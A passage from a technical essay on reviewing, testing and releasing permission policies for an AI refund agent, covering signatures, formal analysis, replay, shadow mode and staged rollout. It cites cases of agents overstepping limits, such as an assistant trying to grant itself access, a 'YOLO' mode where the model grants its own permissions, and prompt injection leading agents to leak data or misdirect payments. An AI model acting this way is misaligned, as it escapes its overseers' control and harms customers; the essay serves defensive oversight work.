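Version 8 contains one change of each kind. If the retailer keeps them together, either the gift-card ban waits for signatures that only the $800 limit needs, or the managers, hurrying to stop the fraud, sign the whole file and raise the limit without much thought.

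The ban should go first, but version 7 contains no control on where refunds go. Goujon limits hurried changes to controls already in the signed policy, so applying the scheme strictly would make the ban wait.

The retailer could reasonably relax that requirement for Cedar. Adding a `forbid` rule can turn an Allow into a Deny but never the reverse, so nobody has to judge whether the change tightens the policy. The same is true of deleting a `permit` rule. Editing a condition inside an existing rule does not guarantee this, as AWS's bulk-discount example showed, so such edits should take the slow track unless an analysis proves that they only tighten the policy.

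The head of refunds can therefore impose the ban on top of version 7 this afternoon and tell the risk manager. Version 8 then restates the ban and adds the $800 limit for lost parcels, and it needs both signatures before it takes effect. The signatories should still read the ban, since version 8 will make it permanent. They may notice, for instance, that a customer who paid with a gift card has no other way to get the money back.

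### What the reviewer should see

The reviewer should start with the requests whose outcome changes, which the retailer can find by running the old and new policies on the same requests. The edited text is a poor basis for a decision. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that even simple policies are hard to check for unintended permissions, and that verifying that a modified policy does just what its editor intended takes real work.

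| Request | Version 7 | Version 8 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| $620 refund to a card; carrier confirms the loss | Refuse | Allow | The higher limit for lost parcels |
| $300 refund to a gift card | Allow | Refuse | The gift-card ban |
| $50 refund with no destination given | Allow | Refuse | A side effect of the ban's wording |

Each row should come with last month's count and a few real examples. The last row shows why the list is useful. Someone reading the Cedar text sees a ban on gift cards and may not think about refunds with no destination. There might be none, or they might include every refund from an old checkout page.

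The retailer should compare version 8 with version 7, the last version that two people signed. If it compared version 8 with today's policy, the ban would not appear in the list because it is already in force, and nobody would review it.

The closest experiment concerns single actions rather than policy changes.

 

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny single actions proposed by an agent. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name in the request all look fine.

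| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

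Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95 percent credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The analysis was not preregistered. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two fullest displays.

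Hossain and colleagues also linked each stated consequence to the events behind it, so that reviewers could check it. Version 8's list should likewise link each row to the rule responsible for it. The signatures should cover both the exact text and the list. If the author changes a line afterwards, both people should sign again.

### Keeping the policy out of the agent's reach

A permission policy cannot constrain an agent that can change its own permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. They also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval.

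This matters even when the agent isn't malicious. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a product developer recalls testing an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself.

For the refund agent, the policy file is only one of several things to protect:

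| Out of the agent's reach | What the agent could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| The policy repository and the pipeline that loads policies from it | Rewrite a rule, or load an unsigned one |
| The gateway's administrator account | Switch a policy from ACTIVE to LOG_ONLY without changing a word of it |
| The approvers' accounts and mailboxes | Approve its own request |
| The settings that say which calls need approval | Stop the requests from reaching anyone |
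| The tool definitions and the carrier's tracking records | Change the facts on which the rules depend |
| The logs | Remove the evidence |

*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, requires that an agent's credentials never be enough to approve a high-risk change. The developer writing in Biometric Update goes further by giving the right to change permissions to a separate service, which takes the approved details from the approval record, not from the agent. For higher-risk approvals, the person confirms with something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey or a biometric check.

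Coding agents are harder to keep from changing their own settings, because those settings may be among the files they edit. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), settings files inside a project can't switch Claude Code into its riskier permission modes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the tool's model-based reviewer blocks changes to the agent's own permission settings by default.

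An agent can also widen its policy without editing a file. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found two proposals that update the policy from users' decisions to allow or deny actions and give users no way to prevent or undo the update. Under such a system, a supervisor who hastily approves a few unusual refunds would change the policy without knowing it. The retailer should apply each approval only to the refund in question.

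### Tired reviewers

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of these prompts concern harmless commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers stopped it. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

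The testers had no projects at stake, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing these prompts with a model by default. Still, the result fits with Yan's experiment, in which people approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came to them for approval under their own rules. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

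Tired people also loosen policies. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Clicking "don't ask again" loosens the policy with only one person's approval and no review.

The retailer might see only a few changes to its refund policy in a month, so the signatories can spend an afternoon on each. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts. Some of the rejected plans probably reflect differences in taste, but people seem to read a plan more closely than a prompt.

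The retailer could easily lose this advantage by sending the signatories every corrected comment. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) varied the number of prompts in a simulation and found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are important. Its fatigue model was an assumption, so this is weak support for a fairly obvious point. The retailer could also use Anthropic's test by occasionally adding a faulty draft to the queue, with its release blocked, to see whether anyone objects.

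### Letting a model review the policy

The same experiment supports using a model reviewer. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't fall as sessions grew longer. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, the reviewer blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

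The strongest evidence against relying on the reviewer also comes from that earlier evaluation, in which it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions where an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic calls the reviewer "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and in its later announcement it still advises people to check high-stakes production changes themselves.

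All of this evidence concerns commands. The evidence for policies is indirect, because researchers have measured how well models write policies rather than how well they review them. *Reparo* (2026) compared the decisions of model-written policies with independently generated answers. The decisions matched the answers in 82.0 to 86.5 percent of cases for Cedar and 76.3 to 80.2 percent for Rego, another policy language.

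*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that a model given a single attempt made mistakes in 62.5 percent of the policies meant to deny something. Some of these faulty policies relied on default deny instead of an explicit ban. In version 8, that mistake would allow gift-card refunds under $500, because the ordinary refund permission covers them.

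A model that makes a mistake when writing a policy change may well miss it when reviewing the change. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots and may fall for the same malicious input. Two agents checking each other therefore give less protection than two people. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but want a human to approve them as well when the stakes are high.

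For a policy that pays out money, a sensible compromise is to let a model read every draft and send back any that look wrong, while the two signatures still come from people. The model should probably not see the author's arguments. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and found that the reviewer did worse when it saw those messages and the tools' output. For version 8, the model could get the managers' original request, the rules and the list of changed decisions.

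### When to review a policy that nobody has edited

An unedited policy also needs a review when something around the agent changes.

| Event | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The agent can now issue store credit | Whether this offers a way around the gift-card ban |
| A new model | The retailer moves to its supplier's latest model | Whether the agent still uses its permissions as expected |
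| A new class of data | Order records now include bank details | Whether the agent should still read whole records |
| More autonomy | Supervisors stop checking refunds over $300 | Whether the $500 limit assumed that someone was checking |

Reviewers should assess a change before it takes effect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents at different levels of autonomy and under changes in tools, models and access to resources.

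Software can catch some changes that people forget to report. Kaptein and colleagues propose registering each agent's purpose, owner, risk class and tools, together with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the agent's definition. The policy engine recomputes the hash at the start of each task. If someone has rewritten the prompt or added a tool to the definition, the hashes differ, and the engine can stop the agent until someone reviews the change.

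The fingerprint won't change if the supplier updates a model under the same name, or if the data team adds bank details to the order records. So the people who make those changes have to report them, but they may not know that a refund policy depends on their work. The retailer can add a question about agents to the checklists that its purchasing and data teams already use. A scheduled access review should find whatever they miss, though perhaps months later.

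## Testing a policy before it is enforced

Two careful people can approve version 8 and still not know how it will treat next week's customers. The retailer can learn a good deal about this before enforcing it by trying a short list of fixed cases, analysing the rules mathematically, running them over old tool calls, and evaluating them on live traffic without acting on the decisions. These tests catch different faults, so a policy that passes one still needs the others.

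### Fixed cases

The draft of version 8 lists nine sample requests and the required answer to each. A test program sends the requests to the policy engine and blocks the release if any answer is wrong. The test takes seconds, so the retailer can run it after every edit.

Requests that the policy must always refuse should stay on the list permanently. For the refund agent, these are a change to a payout account and, since the fraud, a refund to a gift card. If somebody adds a permission in two years that is broad enough to allow one of them, the tests will still reveal it.

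A test can pass even when the policy refuses a request for the wrong reason. Suppose the only gift-card case on the list were a $700 refund for a damaged item. If an editor accidentally deleted the gift-card ban, the policy would still refuse that request because no permission covers the amount, so the test would not detect the deletion. The test program should therefore also check which rule caused the refusal, which Cedar reports.

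A test also has to check the record that contains the policy's decision. Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, sent refunds of $500 and $2,000 through an AgentCore gateway with a $1,000 limit. Kanno had set the policy engine to record decisions without enforcing them, so both refunds succeeded. The application logs for the two looked the same. Only the trace, a detailed record of each request's path through the system, recorded a deny decision for the $2,000 refund.

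Nine cases can't cover much of what customers ask for. For instance, all nine in version 8's draft assume that an order ships in one parcel.

### Formal analysis

Formal analysis covers every possible request at once. A program turns the rules into a formula, and a solver checks whether any request could break a stated property. If none can, the property is proved. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample, which is a request that breaks the property.

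The gift-card ban makes a small example. Let *a* be the amount of a refund, *s* the carrier's status and *d* the destination. Version 8 lets the refund agent issue a refund exactly when this is true:

```
(a < 500  or  (a < 800 and s = "lost"))
and  d is present  and  d ≠ "gift_card"
```

A reviewer can prove that version 8 never allows a refund to a gift card by adding the condition `d = "gift_card"` and looking for a solution. No solution exists, whatever the amount or the carrier's status, because a destination can't both equal and differ from `"gift_card"`.

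Now suppose a manager claims that version 8 never allows a refund of $500 or more. With `a ≥ 500` added, the constraints do have a solution, such as a $500 refund to a bank card for a lost parcel. The manager's claim was wrong, and this refund is part of the change the retailer wanted.

Cedar's current command-line tool can check whether two sets of rules are equivalent, whether one implies the other, and whether they are disjoint, meaning that they never both allow the same request. To check the gift-card property, the retailer could write a one-rule policy that permits every refund to a gift card and test whether it is disjoint from version 8.

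These checks depend on someone thinking of the right property. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes a method, change-impact analysis, that needs no stated property. The paper's program, Margrave, compares two versions of a policy and lists the requests whose outcomes differ.

The example used to demonstrate Margrave is a university's policy on grades. Faculty may assign both internal grades and the external grades that students finally receive. The university adds teaching assistants, and a careless editor gives them all the rights of faculty. Margrave finds eight changes that grant new access, four of which involve external grades. Anyone who knows that assistants should handle only internal grades can see the mistake in that list. When the original policy is compared with a correct version, Margrave lists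 only changes involving assistants and internal grades.

Margrave treats each role, action and resource as a yes-or-no variable and builds a decision diagram for each version of a policy. It then merges the two diagrams into one whose endpoints pair the old and new results, such as "no permission before, permission now". For a working conference-management program with 50 variables, this comparison took 2 milliseconds once Margrave had converted both policies. Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, a later manual, gives an example of the kind of case Margrave finds, in which a reviewer who is also an author asks to read a paper that the conference has assigned to them despite a conflict of interest.

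The 2005 program left out complex conditions, such as the number comparison a refund limit needs. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a later open-source tool for Cedar policies, built on a solver that can handle such conditions. The tool compares two sets of rules and labels the new one equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. In AWS's example, a developer splits one rule of a photo-sharing application into three to make it easier to read. The tool labels the result "less permissive" because a new ban on private photos also stops owners from seeing their own.

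For refunds, a comparison of versions 7 and 8 would return "incomparable", since each allows some refunds that the other refuses. That result doesn't help a signatory much. The retailer can learn more by comparing in two steps. Version 7 with the gift-card ban added should be less permissive than version 7, and version 8 should be more permissive than this intermediate version. If the second comparison also returned "incomparable", version 8 would contain a restriction that nobody had asked for.

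*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves that five analyses used in an AWS service miss no counterexamples and report no false ones, assuming that the solver is correct and the data is well formed. The proofs cover a model of the analyses. The production service runs a translation into another programming language, which AWS tests against the model every day. A demonstration tool built on the model found likely authoring mistakes in three of eight example applications, with typical solving times under 40 milliseconds. These were redundant rules and rules that hid one another, which don't necessarily give anyone unintended access.

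AgentCore analyses a new rule together with all the rules already in the engine, according to AWS's *Policy create and update*. But AWS's sample command for creating a trial policy sets `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, so anyone who copies it skips the analysis.

A proof about the rules doesn't verify the data they receive. If the payment service spells the destination `giftcard`, the proof about `"gift_card"` still holds, but the agent can pay refunds to gift cards anyway. The proof also doesn't show how many customers a change affects. The retailer needs real requests to measure that.

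### Replay

The retailer runs version 8 on the last 12,000 recorded refund calls, about 20 days' worth. Version 8 permits 180 calls that version 7 refused.

Of these, 150 are for lost parcels, as intended. The other 30 are for damaged items that had arrived. In each case, the retailer had shipped the order in several parcels and the carrier had lost one of the others. The tracking lookup returns "lost" if any parcel in the order is missing, so a customer whose $20 cable was lost could claim $700 for a phone that had arrived with a scratch.

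Formal analysis couldn't have found this fault, because the rule works as written but the lookup gives it the wrong parcel status. At 30 calls in 20 days, version 8 would have wrongly paid an average of 1.5 refunds a day, each of at least $500. The retailer fixes the lookup so that it returns the status of the parcel that held the item.

The old log may not contain all the data that a replay needs. Version 7 didn't check the carrier's status, so its log probably doesn't include it. If the retailer replays the calls without that status, version 8 refuses every refund of $500 or more, and the test shows no new permissions. The retailer has to use the carrier's history to find the status at the time of each call, because a parcel marked lost on Monday may turn up on Thursday.

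*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of rule-based guardrails, had a similar problem because its rules needed arguments missing from the agent's original calls. The researchers paused the agent at each call and had it supply the missing argument. They checked the answer, then rolled the agent back to continue with its original call, so the check didn't influence the rest of the run. If the agent chose a different tool or changed its arguments, they tried up to five more times before marking the result "unknown". The retailer should likewise count calls it can't reconstruct separately from refusals.

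Policy decisions are reliable when they are based on the right facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) compared a deterministic checker's decisions on finished runs with its decisions in a simulation of live checking, and the two sets matched on all 2,975 tool calls. This is expected of a deterministic program, but it confirms that an accurate replay shows what the policy's decision on each recorded call would have been.

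Replay can also find rules that refuse too much. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a language model to turn written company policies into rules. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two lookup tools the agent needed to authenticate the user. A simple check of the rules and tool definitions can catch that deadlock. For subtler cases, they replayed the rules over recordings of an agent that worked without them and examined the runs in which it completed its task. One rule would have refused 95.9 percent of the calls to one tool in those runs.

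The test flags a rule for a given tool if it refuses at least 90 percent of calls to that tool. No rule reached that threshold in the two customer-service domains in Yu and colleagues' final evaluation. The highest refusal rate was 83.3 percent, based on only six calls, and one rule never came up in a successful run. The researchers call their figures "a screening result rather than a certificate".

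When the retailer replays version 8 with the corrected lookup, the 30 wrong permissions disappear. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the correction works, since the same recordings led to it. The retailer still needs to test version 8 on calls that nobody has looked at yet.

### Shadow mode

Shadow mode evaluates new rules against live requests without enforcing them. AgentCore calls this `LOG_ONLY` and uses the same name for two settings, one for a single rule and one for the whole engine. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes the engine-wide setting.

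| | Engine set to `ENFORCE` | Engine set to `LOG_ONLY` |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set to `ACTIVE` | Enforced | Only logged |
| Rule set to `LOG_ONLY` | Only logged | Only logged |

If the retailer puts the whole engine into `LOG_ONLY` to test version 8, it also switches off the $500 limit and the ban on changing payout accounts. Kanno's $2,000 refund went through under this setting. Putting the whole engine into `LOG_ONLY` suits a new agent that isn't yet handling real money. To test a change to a working policy, the retailer should leave the engine on `ENFORCE` and put only the new rule into `LOG_ONLY`.

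AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two metrics to watch. `LogOnlyMatches` counts the requests to which the rule being tested applied, and `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` counts those whose outcome it would have changed. If the second count stays at zero, AWS treats this as a sign that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic.

Zero counts need checking, however, because a ban that never applies due to a spelling mismatch also leaves both counts at zero. AWS publishes a separate count of incomplete evaluations, and a trial with many of them may have missed flips. Zero is the wrong target for a loosening rule, because the retailer wants to see flips for lost parcels. Someone has to read the flips and decide which are right.

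AgentCore's flip counts can also mislead, because it tests each trial rule with all the active rules but without the other trial rules. Suppose the retailer put both of version 8's new rules into `LOG_ONLY` at the same time, and a customer asked for $700 on a gift card for a lost parcel. Version 8 as a whole would refuse the request, but AgentCore would test the new permission without the gift-card ban and count a flip from refusal to permission. The problem doesn't arise if the retailer has already enforced the ban, as it should have during the fraud.

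A trial permission also cannot show the effect of narrowing an existing one. If the retailer wanted to lower the ordinary limit from $500 to $300, it might test a permission for refunds under $300. AgentCore would report no flips, because the active permission would still allow everything up to $500. The retailer would have to write the trial rule as a ban on ordinary refunds of $300 or more.

### How much a clean trial proves

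After correcting the lookup, the retailer runs the lost-parcel rule in shadow mode for five days, or 3,000 calls. At the rate seen in the replay, it can expect about 38 intended flips, few enough for one person to read. Suppose that person finds no unintended flips.

The true rate could still be above zero. If version 8 would wrongly allow a share *p* of calls, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 calls is (1 − *p*)^3,000, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent. So, at 95 percent confidence, the trial rules out rates above roughly 0.1 percent, or 0.6 calls a day. At just under $800 each, those calls could cost the retailer up to about $480 a day. For any trial with no wrongly allowed calls, dividing 3 by the number of calls gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at 95 percent confidence.

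The trial gives good evidence that the correction worked. If the fault still affected 0.25 percent of calls, as it did originally, the chance of 3,000 calls without a fault would be about 1 in 1,800.

Ruling out even one wrong refund a month would take about 54,000 calls without an error, or 90 days. Few retailers would hold back a useful change for that long. A staged release is usually a better use of the time because it exposes only a small share of customers to any remaining fault.

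The calculation also assumes that the calls are independent and that next month's calls will resemble this week's. A fraud ring that files 40 similar claims in an afternoon breaks the first assumption, and the holiday season breaks the second. Counting flips also misses any fault that versions 7 and 8 share, such as allowing two $450 refunds on one order.

### What recorded traffic leaves out

More recorded calls would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but they would still come from an agent working under version 7. Under version 8, the agent will get different refusals and may make different calls, which is a limit specific to testing agents.

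When the gift-card ban blocks a refund in replay, the recorded conversation continues as though the customer had been paid. A live agent might instead ask for another card, hand the case to a person, or try to issue store credit.

A replay can undercount the calls that a loosening change will allow. The retailer's agent has instructions never to refund $500 or more, so it probably sent most large claims to a supervisor without making a refund call. The 150 lost-parcel refunds in the replay are only the times it tried anyway. Once the retailer updates the instructions to match version 8, the agent could attempt many more.

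AgentCore widens this gap for new tools. AWS explains that when an agent asks which tools are available, the gateway leaves out any that the current policy would always refuse. An earlier section suggested a separate tool for lost parcels that looks up the tracking record itself. Nothing in version 7 permits that tool, so the agent never sees or calls it. A trial permission probably wouldn't reveal it either, because AWS says that `LOG_ONLY` rules don't change what callers experience. The retailer would then see zero flips for a rule that might allow thousands of dollars in payouts a day.

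Replaying recorded calls gives a fair comparison of policies only until their decisions put the agents in different situations. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) sampled each of an agent's requests once and replayed it unchanged under four policies, so that any difference came from the policy. If a policy refused the request, the agent got one chance to recover. The study left those recoveries out of the comparison because the agents' situations already differed.

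The results from Yu and colleagues allow a rough check of how far off replay can be. They ran agents on τ²-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark, with and without their rules enforced. The table counts calls that changed something, such as a booking. The "left after removal" column is the unrestricted total minus the calls that broke the policy, which is roughly what a perfect replay would predict.

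| Agent and domain | Calls without rules | Broke the policy | Left after removal | Calls with rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, airline | 353 | 234 | 119 | 116 |
| Main model, retail | 611 | 188 | 423 | 582 |
| Llama 3.3, airline | 413 | 359 | 54 | 28 |

This assumes that both conditions had the same number of runs and that the last column leaves out blocked calls. If so, replay would have been almost exactly right for the main model in the airline domain. But replay can also predict too few calls or too many. In retail, the agent made 159 more calls than predicted, and 542 of its 582 calls followed the policy. It may have obtained the customer's confirmation after a refusal and then tried again. Llama 3.3 made about half as many calls as predicted, yet completed more of its tasks than it had without rules.

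In a separate test on simulated banking, attackers tried to get the agent to send money to their account. The rules blocked every such payment, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent the money to someone the account holder had paid before, which the rules allowed. A replay of only the calls to the attacker's account would have missed these transfers.

*LEANGUARD* (2026), which enforces rules written in a language for mathematical proofs, also used τ²-bench. When the researchers replayed runs without enforcement, they found at least 33 forbidden calls that had gone through and changed something. With enforcement on, the system stopped 1,702 calls. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the larger one counts every stopped call across two sets of runs. Repeated attempts may explain some of the gap, but how much is unclear from the totals alone.

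In the same study, the wording of a refusal affected how many tasks agents completed. They completed 72.7 percent without enforcement, 68.9 percent with a bare refusal and 70.9 percent with feedback, which was not significantly worse than without enforcement. Results varied by model, and with feedback one small model gained 4.4 percentage points while a larger one lost 6.5.

Enforcement can also make conversations longer. *PolicyGuard* (2026) compared two ways of checking an agent's calls on tasks that change data, and found that one added 1.5 to 2.3 times as many turns as the other. A retailer that pays for each model call, or whose customers give up after ten messages, would want to know about the extra turns before release.

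### Simulated runs with the policy enforced

To see how the agent reacts to the new policy, the retailer has to run the agent with the policy enforced. The retailer can do this in a copy of its systems, with invented orders, a payment service that moves no money, and a language model playing the customers. The agent should have the same model, instructions, tools and refusal messages as it will in production.

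Some systems let the operator configure how an agent reacts to a refusal. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, treats denials as a normal part of its operation and uses the agent's instructions to set the response. In one mode, a model works out which permission is missing and waits for the user to approve it. In another, called YOLO, the model grants the permission itself and the agent tries again until it succeeds. An operator would learn little from a simulation in YOLO mode about how the same agent behaves when refusals are final.

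*AgentLTL (2026)*, a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, makes a similar distinction. Its "block-and-warn" setting stops a forbidden call once but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. Its "soft-block" setting ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule. The retailer's gateway refuses a gift-card refund however many times the agent attempts it, so the simulation has to do the same.

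For version 8, the test customers could include someone whose lost parcel was worth $650, someone with a scratched phone and a missing cable, and a fraudster who insists on a gift card. The retailer should run each scenario under both versions and check what the agent does after every refusal. The useful measures are the amount of money wrongly paid out, the number of honest customers left without a refund, and any new tools the agent starts using.

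One run per scenario isn't enough, because an agent that behaves well once may have been lucky. In Yu and colleagues' airline tests, the main agent without rules succeeded in all five attempts at a task about half as often as it succeeded in a single attempt. With the rules enforced, its five-attempt success rate was about two-thirds of its single-attempt rate.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* puts the cost of a benchmark run at about $80, for benchmarks of 50 to 300 tasks. At that rate, 3,000 simulated requests would cost roughly $800 to $4,800, depending on the length of the tasks and the price of the model. That is affordable for a policy change that could let an agent pay out $800 at a time, but not for every correction to a comment.

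*ActPlane* (2026) suggests a way to combine replay and simulation that takes fewer resources. A coding agent produced five test runs for each of 38 rules, two that followed the rule and three that broke it, for a total of 190. The evaluation replayed each run and then let a live agent continue for up to five more steps to see whether it returned to compliance after a refusal. The retailer could take the gift-card refunds from its log, replay each conversation up to the refund, refuse the refund, and let the agent continue in the test system.

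Simulated customers are probably politer and less inventive than real fraudsters. The simulation can show that the agent sometimes offers store credit after a refusal, but it can't reliably estimate how often customers will exploit that.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Simulation matters most for rules that depend on earlier actions. Suppose the retailer adds a cap of $800 on total refunds per order. The fixed cases now have to be sequences of requests. If an agent requests two $450 refunds on the same order, the policy should allow the first and refuse the second, which would bring the total to $900.

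Replay also becomes harder, because each decision changes the facts for the next. Suppose version 7 refused a $620 refund for a lost parcel and then allowed a $400 partial refund on the same order, while version 8 would have allowed the $620. If the test program uses the recorded history, nothing has been paid when the $400 request arrives, so the cap allows it. If the program carries version 8's own decisions forward, the customer has already received $620, so the cap refuses the $400. But a customer who had received $620 might never have asked for the $400, so the program may be testing a request that wouldn't have been made, even if its arithmetic is right.

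Kaptein and colleagues propose keeping a few running values for each task, such as the number of steps so far and whether a person has approved anything, instead of rereading the task's whole history. A replay has to rebuild these values in the right order. Rules that depend only on the agent, such as a requirement that it have a registered owner, need no history, so the retailer can check them before the task begins.

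Their scheme also allows rules that return a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the proposed action breaks that rule. The engine combines the scores like this:

```
combined score = 1 − (1 − score 1) × (1 − score 2) × ...
```

Suppose the retailer sends a refund request to a supervisor when the combined score passes 0.3. One rule gives a score of 0.2 if the customer has had another refund this month, and another gives 0.2 if the delivery address changed after the order. A customer who triggers only one of these rules gets an automatic refund, but one who triggers both scores 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 and has to wait for a supervisor. Seven rules that each give 0.05 also pass the threshold, with a combined score of about 0.302.

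The formula gives the true probability of at least one violation only if the rules fail independently. With two scores of 0.2, the true probability could be as low as 0.2 if both scores describe the same suspicious customers, and it is 0.4 if the violations never coincide. Kaptein and colleagues also acknowledge that current systems often use such scores as rough measures of severity without checking them against actual violations.

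Cedar doesn't add up suspicion scores in this way, so version 8 avoids the problem. A retailer that does use scores should test combinations of rules as well as each rule alone. A test program can quickly cover the 45 pairs among ten rules, but there are 1,024 possible combinations, not all of which will occur in practice. Kaptein and colleagues think that finding the ones that matter requires resource-intensive simulation of realistic sequences of actions, and that the tools for managing large sets of interacting rules don't exist yet. In the meantime, they recommend first logging the combined score without acting on it. The retailer can then see how many honest customers a threshold of 0.3 would send to a supervisor before it makes any of them wait.

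## Releasing a new version and returning to an earlier one

Version 8 has its two signatures, and five days in shadow mode turned up no unintended flips, but the retailer hasn't yet used it to decide a real refund. The retailer could switch all 600 daily requests to it at once, or enforce it on a small share and increase that share in steps. Either way, someone may have to withdraw version 8 quickly, and that is much easier to plan before the release than during an incident.

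### Releasing version 8 in stages

At 5 percent of traffic, version 8 decides about 30 calls a day, and version 7 with the gift-card ban decides the other 570. By the calculation used for the shadow trial, the retailer needs 299 calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 percent of calls. Version 8 reaches that number in 10 days at 5 percent of traffic, or in one day at 50 percent, but rarer faults take longer to appear.

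| Share of calls affected | Calls for a 95% chance of seeing it | Days at 5% of traffic | Days at 50% | Days at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25% (the split-parcel fault found in replay) | 1,197 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 | 10 | 5 |

About three of the 299 calls will be faulty, whether they take ten days or half a day. Applying the new version to a smaller share of requests limits how many wrong refunds build up before anyone notices. If the fault went unnoticed over a weekend of about 1,500 requests, the agent would pay about 15 wrong refunds at full traffic, worth up to $12,000. At 5 percent of traffic, it would probably pay one or none.

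These figures assume that someone recognises a wrong refund when they see it, and that the calls trigger the new rule. In the replay, only about 7.5 calls a day were for lost parcels above the old limit. At 5 percent of traffic, the new rule would decide about four refunds in ten days, which is little evidence. A reasonable plan might be ten days at 5 percent to catch gross errors, then ten days at 50 percent, when the rule would decide about 38 lost-parcel refunds and a person could still read them all.

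Shadow mode has already tested the rule's decisions on live requests. The staged release shows how the agent and customers behave once those decisions are enforced. If customers hear that the agent pays lost-parcel claims under $800 without asking a supervisor, any change in their claims will appear only after enforcement begins.

The retailer should assign each order to one version, for instance by order number, and keep it there. It could run a separate gateway for each version and send 5 percent of orders to the new one. If it instead chose a version at random for every call, with the same 5 percent chance of the new one, a customer whose $700 claim version 7 had refused could keep asking. After 14 attempts, the chance of having reached version 8 at least once would be slightly over half.

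For the same reason, the gift-card ban shouldn't go out in stages. A ban that covers 5 percent of orders leaves the other 95 percent open to the fraud. Goujon similarly applies tightening changes immediately but requires a minimum wait between loosening changes, so that agents don't swing between incompatible rules. The suggested waits are based on an analogy with control theory and run from seconds to minutes. Gathering evidence takes days, so it will usually determine how soon a rule can be loosened.

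The retailer can also raise the limit in stages. Version 8 could begin with a $600 limit for every lost parcel, then move to $700 and $800, and both signatories could approve all three steps together. The new rule would apply to more customers from the first day, and each mistake would cost less. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to widen the scope and when to take access back.

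Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, has released its software in stages for years. Each team must define in advance which measurements count as success or failure, how the release will expand, and what happens if a step fails. New software goes first to Cloudflare's employees, then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. If a measurement indicates failure, the system automatically restores the old version.

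A permission policy is a form of configuration. Until recently, Cloudflare sent configuration changes everywhere within seconds, without these steps. After two large outages in late 2025, it built a tool that packages a configuration change and releases it in the same gradual way (Cloudflare, 2026).

### What happened when Google skipped the stages

On June 12, 2025, a change to policy data took down a large part of Google Cloud. The trade publication ITPro wrote in *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* that status trackers showed tens of thousands of outage reports for Google Cloud, Spotify, Discord and other services. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted in full as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), explains how the change caused the outage.

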